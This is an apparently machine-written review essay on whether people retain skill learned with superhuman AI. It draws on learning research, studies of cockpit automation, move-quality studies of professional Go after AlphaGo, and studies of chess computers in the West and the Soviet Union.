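# Do people learn lasting skill from superhuman AI, or only borrow it?

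## Learned skill, borrowed performance and how to tell them apart

People often play board games, write software, read medical images and answer customers better with help from artificial intelligence (AI), but this does not show whether they become more skilled. A chess player who copies moves from an engine, a program that rates every possible move, will beat almost anyone while using it. Without the engine, the same player may be stronger than before, weaker, or no different. The question is clearest for superhuman AI, which performs a task better than the best human. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go programs overtook the best professionals about two decades later, so players of these two games have unusually long experience with stronger machines. Much of the research outside these games concerns AI that is useful but not better than every expert.

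Assisted performance is how well a person does while the AI is available. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does without it. Researchers measure unassisted performance with a withdrawal test, which takes the AI away from people who have been using it. A withdrawal test on the same afternoon shows little about whether a skill will last. To learn that, researchers need a delayed test, held days, weeks or months after the help ended. Retention is the skill that remains after the delay. Transfer is the ability to use what one has learned on new problems. A student who can solve only the ten equations from the lesson shows retention without transfer.

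Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, named long-term performance and transfer as the two goals of training. They criticized trainers for assuming that whatever speeds up improvement during training will achieve both, when often it doesn't.

### Why a good practice score can mislead

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on the difference between the two. It defines performance as what an instructor can observe during or immediately after training, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. Either can improve without the other. In a 1930 experiment, rats that wandered a maze for ten days without reward seemed to be learning nothing. When food appeared on day eleven, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had received food all along.

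The opposite case, good performance with little learning, matters more here. In a 1968 experiment by Baker, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, and some had another person physically guide their movements. The guided group did better during training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

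Guidance is one of several conditions that make practice scores overstate what people have learned. Practising one kind of task at a time is another. In 1979, Shea and Morgan had people learn three patterns of arm movement, with 18 attempts at each. One group finished all its attempts at one pattern before starting the next, while the other practised the patterns in an unpredictable order. The first group was faster in training, but the mixed group was faster overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later, and also did better on a pattern that neither group had practised. Rohrer and Taylor found the same reversal in mathematics when students practised calculating the volumes of four kinds of solid and took a test a week later. A plausible reason is that a student doing a fourth problem of the same kind in a row already knows which formula to use, but has to work that out on the test.

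Learners are poor judges of how much they have learned. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students thought that cramming study into one block works better than spacing it out, although a century of evidence shows the opposite. People's reports that an AI has taught them a lot should therefore count for much less than test results.

None of these experiments involved AI. Baker's guiding hand resembles what this literature calls answer-giving help, which supplies the solution rather than a hint, an alert or feedback after an attempt. This resemblance is a reason to run withdrawal tests on AI users, but it can't replace them. The experiments also don't show that harder practice is always better. Effort helps when it makes the learner rehearse something the later task requires, and a lot of effort doesn't do that.

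### Two comparisons, two answers

Suppose a learner scores 50 on a test, 80 with an AI's help, and 55 after the AI is gone. A second learner, who also started at 50, does the same exercises without AI and ends at 65. Researchers call a group of learners like the second one a practice control.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The first learner now, against her own past | 55 − 50 | +5 |
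| The first learner now, against practice alone | 55 − 65 | −10 |
| The first learner now, against herself with AI | 55 − 80 | −25 |

Her skill rose by 5 points, but it is 10 points lower than it would have been if she had done the same exercises without AI. A headline that reports only one of these comparisons will mislead some readers. The 25-point drop is the most striking number in the table but the least informative about her skill, because it reflects how much the AI was contributing. A similar drop would appear even if she had learned a great deal.

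*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) turns this reasoning into a protocol for testing people who use AI to check whether claims are true. Its main measure is the average score after one kind of practice minus the average score after another, both on a later test with new claims and no AI. For the two learners above, the difference is −10. Trattner separates this from "tool-removal cost", which is the difference that having the tool available makes to current performance. He warns that, despite its name, tool-removal cost measures neither lost skill nor dependence.

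His protocol also has a group that does no extra practice, because some of the 5-point gain may come from having seen the test before. If a third person spends the time on something unrelated and still scores 53 at the second sitting, then only 2 of the 5 points come from practising with AI. Practising with AI can therefore improve scores more than no practice but less than practising alone, and a study needs both comparison groups to show this. A study that finds no statistically significant difference between groups has not shown that they are equal, because it may have had too few people to detect a difference.

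In real studies, people who lose an assistant in the middle of a session may do badly because they are annoyed or thrown off. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human capability, therefore cautions that a drop right after removal may reflect motivation as well as missing skill. A delayed test reduces that problem. Differences in study time also complicate the comparison. If the AI user finished the exercises in half the hours and spent the rest learning something else, a 10-point shortfall might be acceptable. It is therefore worth checking in every trial whether the practice control matched the AI group on tasks or on hours.

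### How AI could build skill, and how it could stop skill from forming

The optimistic case is that learners improve when they find out quickly what they did wrong, and AI can tell them more often than human teachers, who are scarce and get tired. An engine can play a thousand games against a beginner, at any hour and at whatever strength the beginner chooses, and then mark every mistake. Nan Liu, a biomedical data scientist at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, argued similarly in the medical journal JMIR that AI can show medical students far more cases than any single hospital sees, respond at once and adapt to each student's level. Riva and colleagues group these kinds of help under scaffolding, which is support that helps a learner do the hard part. They discuss a proposal that this support should fade as the learner becomes more competent.

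The pessimistic case starts from offloading, which means handing a tool mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. Offloading is common and mostly sensible, as when someone writes a shopping list. Riva and colleagues make the important distinction between offloading a task and offloading the practice that builds a skill. An accountant can let software add up columns without losing anything she needs, but an apprentice programmer who lets an AI find every bug may never learn to find them herself.

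That apprentice is an example of never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the medical use of both terms and of a third, mis-skilling, which means learning something wrong by absorbing an AI's errors. Comparing people with their own past performance can reveal deskilling, but detecting never-skilling requires comparing them with a practice control. The learner who went from 50 to 55 lost no skill, but she learned less than she would have from practice.

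Never-skilling can affect experts as well as students, because expertise is patchy. A doctor with thirty years of experience may meet a rare condition for which she has no mental template, and with that patient she is closer to a beginner. Never-skilling is also harder to notice than deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that an examiner can't detect a decline in a skill a person never had. According to the paper, there was still no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees in August 2026, and its own account of the mechanism is a set of hypotheses.

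*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a formal model of firms whose workers back up an AI, assumes that workers learn most when the AI works half the time. In each period, a fully engaged worker closes a fraction φπ(1 − π) of the gap between present skill and a benchmark, where π is the probability that the AI works and φ sets the pace of learning. Learning falls to zero if the AI never works, because it produces nothing worth studying, and also if it never fails, because the worker gets no practice at standing in for it. The paper also considers other assumptions, including one in which exposure to the AI builds skill. A chess engine that marks every mistake is an obvious counterexample to the first assumption, since it is useful to the learner because it is nearly always right.

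Which of these cases applies probably depends on who makes the first attempt. A randomised trial in chess clubs, described with the other withdrawal experiments, tested what learners keep from such help.

### Factories and cockpits

The worry is much older than current AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about automatic control in chemical plants, power networks and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the jobs that nobody could work out how to automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

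A person who no longer runs the plant does both jobs badly. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now handle the controls like a novice. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people use it less often. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge thinks classroom teaching won't make up for the lost practice, because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback about whether it worked.

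She also worried that the first automated plants, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Her concern covered both deskilling and never-skilling, four decades before those terms became common in medicine. She recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. If managers found that laughable, they should pay for simulator practice. She thought the best automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would so rarely have to intervene.

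Bainbridge offered an argument with scattered evidence. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, putting 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along a route entered in advance. The computer is conventional programmed automation that calculates navigation more exactly than a pilot but has no judgement of its own. The researchers took away the automatic systems in stages and recorded errors large enough to matter on a real flight.

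The pilots' skill at reading instruments and flying by hand held up fairly well. They strayed off course on 1 of 48 assigned segments when they flew the arrival phase by hand using the basic instruments, although only 2 of the 16 reported even occasional practice at flying that way. But they struggled in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the hand-flown conditions.

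The pilots' thinking skills held up less well. Without the flight computer they had to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned in early training and none still practised. They could tune the beacons but had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next. Of the 16 pilots, 7 misplaced the point at which to abandon the landing, 6 failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and only one completed the whole sequence without such an error. The researchers had also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked on it, yet 12 of 16 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of 16 flew on until the stall warning went off.

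Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, or roughly 30% of the variation in errors). Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots' keeping their skills depends on following along with the automation rather than leaving it to run unwatched. The correlation could equally mean that inattentive people navigate badly.

The larger weakness is that the study tested each pilot only once, with no score from before the automated years and no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand. That the skills had decayed is therefore an inference from the pilots' training history. It is a reasonable inference, because an experiment that did have a starting point found the same split. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots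 retained their control skills but not their memory of procedures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the aviation research the best-established template for what automation does to skill. That research is useful for identifying which skills to worry about, but it is a poor guide to how much they decline.

### A teacher stronger than any human

Pilots understand the sums a flight computer does, but a superhuman engine may reach conclusions that nobody understands. This makes it a better teacher in one way and a worse one in another. An engine can recommend moves that experts had dismissed or overlooked for centuries, whereas a human coach can pass on only what people have worked out. Professional Go players began to study such moves after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best of them. But an engine recommends a move by giving a score and a sequence of moves, and the reason for the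 score may lie many moves ahead.

Bainbridge had described this problem in control rooms. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, she asked, how can the human tell which decisions to accept? She argued that the computer would have to work by methods, and at a speed, that the operator could follow, even where this was technically less efficient. Chess engines are not designed to meet this requirement.

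Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tried to measure how far their advice runs beyond what players can calculate. Engines score a position in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn, and attach to the score the sequence of best moves for both sides. The score holds only if the player finds those moves. Barthelemy took the gap Δ between the best and second-best move at each step and assumed that a player finds the best one with probability

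p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ stands for how coarse the player's judgement is. He set it at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. Multiplying the probabilities over eight half-moves (four moves by each side) gives the chance of following the entire line, and the difficulty of the line, its entropy, is S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈). It runs from 0 bits, when every move is obvious, to 8 bits, when every move is a coin toss between two candidates.

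In a line where the best move is half a pawn better at every step, the beginner finds each move with probability 0.62 and the whole line about 2% of the time, for an entropy of 5.5 bits. The expert finds each move with probability 0.993 and the whole line about 95% of the time.

Barthelemy applied the measure to roughly 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship, using the engine Stockfish. He treated 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes, as the most a person can comfortably handle. For beginners, the average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. Experts were mostly below the 4-bit limit in the middle of the game, except in balanced positions (those the engine scored within 100 centipawns of equality), which made up about 64% of all positions. He concluded that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players.

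The direction is surely right, but the numbers should be treated with caution. No players took part. "Beginner" and "expert" are settings of Δ₀, and the 4-bit limit comes from general research on memory. More seriously, the measure counts a position as difficult when two moves are nearly equal in value, which is when picking the second-best move does the least harm, so part of the difficulty in balanced positions is harmless. Players can also learn from a line they cannot follow. A player who cannot calculate why an engine gives up a pawn may still pick up the habit of considering such a sacrifice.

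### Why people hand over practice they need

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models why a learner might have AI do her exercises instead of just checking them, even when doing them herself would help her later. The economists Drew Fudenberg, at MIT, and David Levine, at Royal Holloway in London and Washington University in St. Louis, use a junior researcher as their example.

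The researcher is either unskilled or skilled. In each period she picks a short project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, or a long project, which yields more but only in the next period. A skilled researcher always succeeds. An unskilled one succeeds with probability p_N on her own and with a higher probability p_A if she delegates the project to the AI. Working alone lets her become skilled by the next period, while delegating leaves her unskilled. She weights the next period by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where a low δ means impatience. Resisting temptation lowers her utility by α(τ − r)², where τ is the highest expected immediate payoff available to her, r is the immediate payoff of her choice, and α is the severity of her self-control problem.

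Suppose, for example, that p_N is 0.4, p_A is 0.7, δ is 0.6, and success on the long project is worth 2 after discounting. With no self-control problem (α = 0), delegating the long project yields 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 in every period. Working alone yields 0.8 now and 2 in every period once she is skilled. The discounted average is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.52, which is more than 1.4, so she does the work herself and learns.

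With α at 1.2 and everything else unchanged, she would still work alone and become skilled if there were no AI, for an average of about 0.84. AI raises the best immediate payoff from 0.4 to 0.7, so she gives up more by choosing anything else. Working alone and then being skilled is now worth about 0.72, while delegating the long project is worth about 0.81. She therefore delegates, stays unskilled, and ends up worse off than if the AI had never existed.

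In the model, impatience is the basic reason for delegating, and a sufficiently impatient researcher delegates even without self-control costs (α = 0). Those costs change which project she chooses. They also explain how an optional tool can leave her worse off by her own standards, since without them she could ignore the AI. Fudenberg and Levine find, counterintuitively, that the availability of AI can push a researcher from long projects to short ones even if she never uses it. In other cases it leads her to acquire skill she would otherwise have gone without, because AI makes remaining unskilled less comfortable.

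The paper's results depend on the assumptions that AI is better than an unskilled person but worse than a skilled one, and that doing the work oneself builds more skill than delegating it. For the case in which unused AI changes the choice of project, each further unit of temptation must also be harder to resist than the last. The researcher in the basic model either delegates entirely or not at all, so the model doesn't cover AI that gives hints. The model is also not based on data. It shows that such behaviour could be rational for a tempted person, but not how common it is.

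The first assumption rules out superhuman AI. If a machine outperforms even the most skilled person, someone who can always use it won't improve their output by learning to do without it. They need another reason to learn, such as a risk that the machine will be unavailable when they need it, or a rule against using it. Professional Go players may study with engines for as long as they like, but the rules forbid using them during games.

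## Professional Go players before and after superhuman engines

Professional Go matches are an unusually good record of unassisted performance because players are banned from using engines during them. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Databases hold the moves of professional games going back decades. Since 2017, professionals have studied with engines that play better than any human, but during a match they can use only what they remember and can work out. Every official game since then therefore tests how well they play without the engines, and games from before 2016 provide the baseline.

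AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible, as DeepMind's head Hassabis (2026) recalled in *From games to biology and beyond*. DeepMind published a paper and some of AlphaGo's games, including 50 against itself, but kept the program private, so players could not study with it. The first public engine stronger than any human was Leela, which gained AlphaGo's kind of machine learning in a February 2017 update. An open-source successor, Leela Zero, came out on 25 October 2017, and tools that let players analyse their own games soon followed. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, programs from before AlphaGo scored below 2,000, the best humans score about 3,800, and recent engines score far above 4,000 (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human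 Decision-Making?*).

In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional broke the ban by secretly using an engine in an online tournament game, and she confessed two months later. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports that her early moves in that game lowered her chance of winning by an average of 1.02 percentage points each, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 professional games. Cheating is much harder in face-to-face games with people watching, so it probably explains little of what follows.

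### Better openings after 66 flat years

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found most of the learning there. For each position, the engine KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. It then made the same estimate for the move the player had actually chosen. The score is

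decision quality = 100 − (winning chance after the engine's move − winning chance after the player's move).

If KataGo's move would give a player a 52% chance of winning and her own move gives her 49%, she loses 3 percentage points and scores 97.

Scores barely changed from 1950 to 2016, even though generations of full-time professionals had studied openings from books and in groups. The researchers had expected steady improvement. After 2016 and 2017 the scores rose sharply. The analysis adjusts for which players were active each year, so an influx of stronger newcomers can't explain the rise. The flat decades also serve as a rough control for practice, since they suggest that professionals improved their openings very little by practising without engines. They may have improved at later parts of the game, which the study did not cover.

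Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 through 2019. Before Leela's release in February 2017, a player's move gave on average a 2.47 percentage point lower chance of winning than the engine's best move. Over a player's 15 opening moves, that adds up to about 37 points, though the opponent's similar errors offset much of the loss. After the release, the average loss per move fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%.

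The improvement was gradual. In a version of the analysis that allows for trends, the gain was only about 0.22 points in the first full quarter after the release and then grew by about 0.12 points per quarter. Before the release, players had been improving by less than 0.01 points per quarter. The number of serious errors, defined as moves that lower the winning chance by at least 10 points, fell by 33.7%, and the largest single drop in winning chance in a game shrank by 21.9%.

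Engine scores may overstate how much players improved, because engines both taught the players and graded them. Choi and colleagues graded players with Leela Zero, which many professionals had used for study, and KataGo, like Leela Zero, learned mainly by playing against itself. A player who picks up an engine's habits will score better on its scale even if those habits don't help against people. Since engines beat every human, their scores must have some value, but a difference of half a point might matter only in games between two engines.

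Game results provide a way to check for improvement without using an engine's scores. Players under 27, whose moves improved most, won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjustments for rank and other factors, the gain was 2.4 percentage points. Shin, Kim and Kim found that winners gave away 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88, so the engine's scale is related to winning, though the difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Game results alone can't show that the whole profession improved, because every win is another player's loss, so that part of the claim still depends on the engines' scores.

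### Did the engines cause the improvement?

Neither study of move quality has a control group that was never exposed to engines. After 2017 any professional could download one for free, and there are no records of who used them or how much. Choi and colleagues therefore compared groups that probably differed in how much they used engines. Players under 27 improved more than older players, by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move, although the two groups had followed similar paths before the engines' release. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was far lower. Since some older and Japanese players also used engines, these comparisons probably understate the effect.

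The researchers also checked whether practising with any computer would have been enough. Professionals' moves did not improve after Crazy Stone, a much weaker Go program, was released in 2015. This fits the idea that professionals needed to learn from a program stronger than they were, although chess computers weaker than the best players did help less skilled players.

South Korean military conscripts are the closest thing to a group unexposed to engines. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Conscripts who play Go professionally spend most of that time on base, play in at most one tournament a month, and lack the time and powerful computer that engine study requires. Shin, Kim and Kim compared players who were serving when engines became available with those who were not, using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. After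 Leela Zero came out, the players with access reduced their losses by 0.278 points per move more than the conscripts did (95% confidence interval roughly 0.09 to 0.46).

To check whether army life itself makes people play worse, the researchers ran the same comparison on players who served in 2015, before any strong engine existed, and found no significant effect. This comparison is the best causal evidence in the Go literature, but it measures the combined effect of being cut off from engines and from people who used them. The 2015 check can't separate the two, because opening play hardly changed that year. By 2018 it was changing radically, and conscripts were away from colleagues who discussed the changes every day. A conscript who had stayed at home might have learned much of the new play from them without touching an engine.

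The same data suggest that watching a superhuman player is a poor way to learn from it. Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, professionals could see many of AlphaGo's moves and argued about the reasons for them, but their play hardly improved. It improved once they had engines that showed several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone.

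That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. For the period when players had only AlphaGo's moves, the comparison with conscripts gives a gain of 0.076 points, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.34, which includes both zero and the 0.278 points found later. Players also had fewer superhuman games to study at first and less time to absorb them. At least one anecdote also counts against the conclusion. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* recounts how the European champion Fan Hui lost five private games to AlphaGo, came to see the game differently, and then rose quickly in the world rankings.

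An engine's scores and sequences of moves are also "reasoning" only in a loose sense. Players could test an idea and see how the engine would counter it, but they had to work out the principle themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that newer models can justify their actions in English, but the professionals in these records didn't have that help.

Professional players did have a good way of using engines. In interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, describes reviewing games with an engine to find where the winning chance fell. He counts a drop from 60% to 40% as an error and a drop from 80% to 20% as a critical mistake. The ban on engines in matches guarantees that players make their own attempt before they get this feedback.

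### Memorised moves or better judgement?

The players might have improved just by memorising their engines' moves. This would still count as learning, since they had to recall the moves without help, but it would be narrow, because memorised moves stop being useful once a game reaches an unfamiliar position.

Shin and colleagues studied this question partly by measuring how early in a game players made new moves. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game, and subtracted its number from 60 to get a Novelty Index. A game whose first such move is move 10 therefore has an index of 50. The index had tended to fall over the decades, because a growing archive makes it harder to be original early, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

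The new moves also became better. Before superhuman engines, moves that departed from the record of earlier games scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards they still scored about 0.09 points lower, but the gap had narrowed because new moves improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by only 0.60.

The researchers then ran five tests of whether memorisation could explain these changes. First they removed every move that matched KataGo's best choice, about 40% of the total. The average quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016, so players were doing more than reproducing the engine's first choice. But engines display several good candidates, and a player who memorised the second-best one, or a different engine's top move, would also raise this average.

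The second test measured the quality of moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Quality still rose, so reciting whole openings can't explain the improvement. Memory for parts of the board still could, because a player can use a memorised sequence in one corner even when the other three are unfamiliar.

For the third test, Shin and colleagues examined players' replies after an opponent first departed from the engine's best line. These replies had improved too, though someone who had learned only that line should struggle to answer such a move. This is the most persuasive of the five tests, because coping with an unexpected move is a large part of what people mean by skill. However, players could still have prepared for the most common departures.

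The last two tests examined whether players' new moves were copied from engines. New moves came earlier in the game even when the researchers counted only those that differed from the engine's choice, so not all the new ideas came from copying its top move. The researchers also generated 600,000 moves by having engines play each other and added them to the archive as if they predated the change. If players had been repeating such games, many of their new moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed. At 60 moves per game, however, the added moves make only about 10,000 openings, a small sample of what professionals could have generated on their own computers.

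Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, and the tests support that. Other results suggest that it is a substantial part. Choi and colleagues found that after the release, the rate at which players matched the engine's top choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more for younger players than for older ones. The difference was 2.5 points for its top three choices and 1.8 for its top five. They reasonably take this as proof that players learned from engines, but copying would produce the same pattern, because someone whose general judgement had improved should also find the second- and third-best moves more often. The comparison is imperfect, since players already chose from the top five more often and had less room to improve there.

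The gains were largest in the opening. Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained an advantage over older ones of 0.203 points per move in the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 on average over the first 180. If all the games lasted at least 180 moves, the advantage in moves 31 to 180 was about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of the opening figure. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) found gains in each player's first 50 moves and none in moves 51 to 140.

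Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that players learn less about the middle game because its positions are too complex and differ too much from one game to the next for players to extract lessons from them. This is a better explanation than that of Choi and colleagues, who suggest that players learn less about later stages because there is less uncertainty to resolve once the board fills up. In the Korean records, players gave away the most winning chance per move in the early middle game, at roughly moves 31 to 60 for each player, so they still had plenty to learn there. The professionals retained what they had studied and transferred it to new positions in the opening, but transferred little to the middle game.

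### Everyone plays the same corners

Over centuries, Go players have built up and memorised joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that leave both sides about equally well off. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked the first eight moves of these patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The five most popular patterns from before 2017 quickly fell out of use. The pattern that became most popular afterwards had almost never appeared before, and its share rose quickly to 18.7%. By the engines' estimates, the new patterns are also fairer than the old ones.

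Variety fell at the same time. For about 15 years, the four most common corner patterns had together made up 8% to 13% of the total, but after 2017 their share reached 37%. This is compatible with the rise in novelty because the two studies measure different things. Shin and colleagues measured how early a whole game departs from every earlier game, while Choi and colleagues measured how many professionals choose the same few corner patterns. If the whole profession replaces its old patterns with a few new ones, games can depart earlier from past play and also become more alike.

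The strongest players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021, ten patterns accounted for 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because an engine gives no reasons, only a very good player can understand a new pattern well enough to handle the moves that follow. In their study of move quality, however, weaker players improved more, with losses per move falling by up to 49.3% in the bottom two tenths and up to 44.8% in the top tenth. Both findings can be true, because strong players may take up new patterns faster while weaker players have more mistakes to eliminate.

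Professionals also spend less clock time on standard patterns than they used to, and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare. Memorizing these patterns is sensible, but it should leave players more time for the middle game, which makes the lack of improvement there more striking.

Some professionals dislike how engines have changed Go. Michelle Kim's 2026 feature for MIT Technology Review, *AI Is Rewiring How the World’s Best Go Players Think*, describes players who train to reproduce an engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them. One leading player told her that the machine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, says in the same feature that he learned Go as an art, and that it stops being one "if you copy your moves from an answer key". His complaint is partly about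 beauty, which can't be settled by measuring move quality. It is harder to accept as a claim about skill, because players who copied without any understanding should play badly once an opponent departs from the engine's line, and replies to such departures improved.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo now matches the engine's choice more than 37% of the time, but this is weak evidence of imitation. In the 2023 study, about 40% of all professional moves since 1950 matched KataGo's choice, and most of those players had never seen an engine. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, so they don't show that he copies less than his predecessors either. Digital Watch also reports that engines have helped women, who had long been excluded from elite male training circles and could now study at home. Several have since reached the finals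 of major international tournaments for the first time.

Shin Jin-seo tested his own learning in a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points of territory, and still lost the first game. In the second, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, he opened with a large, well-known corner pattern to leave the engine less open space in which to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, though he had thought he was losing during the middle game. He won the third game by 11.5 points, avoiding fights wherever he could, as the news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

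KataGo won back part of his head start in both of the games he won, although it had only 20 seconds per move and he had five hours. The result still impressed the Korean press, because KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games. It is impossible to say how much of his result he owes to studying with engines, because nobody knows how the best player of 2015 would have done with the same handicap.

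### Players have never stopped studying with engines

Professionals play matches without an engine, but a player may have used one that morning and will probably use one that night to review the game. Digital Watch describes daily training with programs such as KataGo, and many professionals also play practice games against it on their own, according to Lantz in *go lives*. The match records therefore show that professionals play better openings without help while they keep studying with engines. They include no test of players after a long break from engines, and the continued improvement after 2017 may depend on regular study with them.

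Some of the gain seems likely to last without further engine study, because the new corner patterns are now common knowledge and players can learn them from each other's games, just as they learned the old ones. A laboratory experiment described later tests whether a strategy that came from a machine survives as people pass it on. Sharper judgement in unfamiliar positions might fade faster, if it depends on frequent correction.

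Conscription could also help answer this question. The 2020 study used players who were in the army when strong engines arrived and so had not yet learned from them. Men who enlisted later had often trained with engines first and then had to stop. Researchers could compare their openings before, during and after service with those of colleagues who were not serving. This would come close to a delayed test, and the game records needed for it probably already exist.

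## Chess players with computers: what playing records show

Chess players could buy a computer opponent forty years before Go professionals had an engine worth studying with. Chess records therefore cover hobbyists as well as professionals, and machines weaker than a good player as well as superhuman ones. Tournament rules in both games forbid computer help during play, so tournament results show how well people play without it.

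### Computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. No Soviet manufacturer made a competitive one, and a Western embargo on electronics kept foreign machines out, so Soviet players had to wait until about 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this delay to estimate what players learned from the computers. Their data cover more than 500,000 tournament games by over 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000.

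| Years | Western Europe | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1976 | No computers | No computers |
| 1977–1988 | Computers | No computers |
| 1989–2000 | Computers | Computers |

Soviet players kept training without computers in the middle period, from 1977 to 1989, so they serve as a control for the effect of ordinary practice. The method compares changes in strength, so the two groups need not have started at the same level. If Western players gained 30 rating points over some period and Soviet players of the same age gained 19, the researchers would attribute the other 11 points to computers. This inference holds only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. They did so before 1977, moved apart while only the West had computers, and came back together after 1989, a pattern that a general Western advantage would not produce.

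The actual estimate was also 11 Elo points. A gain of that size raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to only 51.6%. But the estimate averages over everyone in a region, whether or not they owned a machine. In a 1987 survey, only about 1.5 million of an estimated 9 million West German chess players owned one.

Elo ratings also don't show improvement that opponents share. A player's rating rises only when they do better than expected against rated opponents, and most of a Western player's opponents had access to computers too. Games between Western and Soviet players are therefore more informative, and in those games access to computers raised the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points. The evidence from move quality is weaker. Western players' average loss per move fell by 0.36 centipawns relative to Soviet players', a change statistically indistinguishable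 from zero.

Gaessler and Piezunka checked whether computers were responsible for players' improvement by comparing their moves with White and with Black. Early chess computers opened every game the same way when they had White, so their owners usually took White themselves and got more practice with those pieces. Western players' moves improved more with White (0.71 centipawns) than with Black (0.38), although the difference could be due to chance.

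These machines were weaker than top players, and the early ones played like amateurs at best. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale that year gained. This pattern also helps to rule out political explanations, because the researchers could compare stronger and weaker players within the same region and year. Players in countries with few chess events gained more than those with plenty of human opponents nearby, and players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments. The computers apparently helped by supplying extra practice against a decent opponent, not by offering insights that a strong human lacked.

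Training against a computer gives players little practice at punishing sudden mistakes, because people blunder when they are tired or distracted and computers don't. In games between the two regions, a blunder by the opponent (a move among the worst 10%) raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to computers, but by 29.6 points for players with access. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that players who trained with computers did not learn to exploit human mistakes, and suggest that a training program should blunder now and then.

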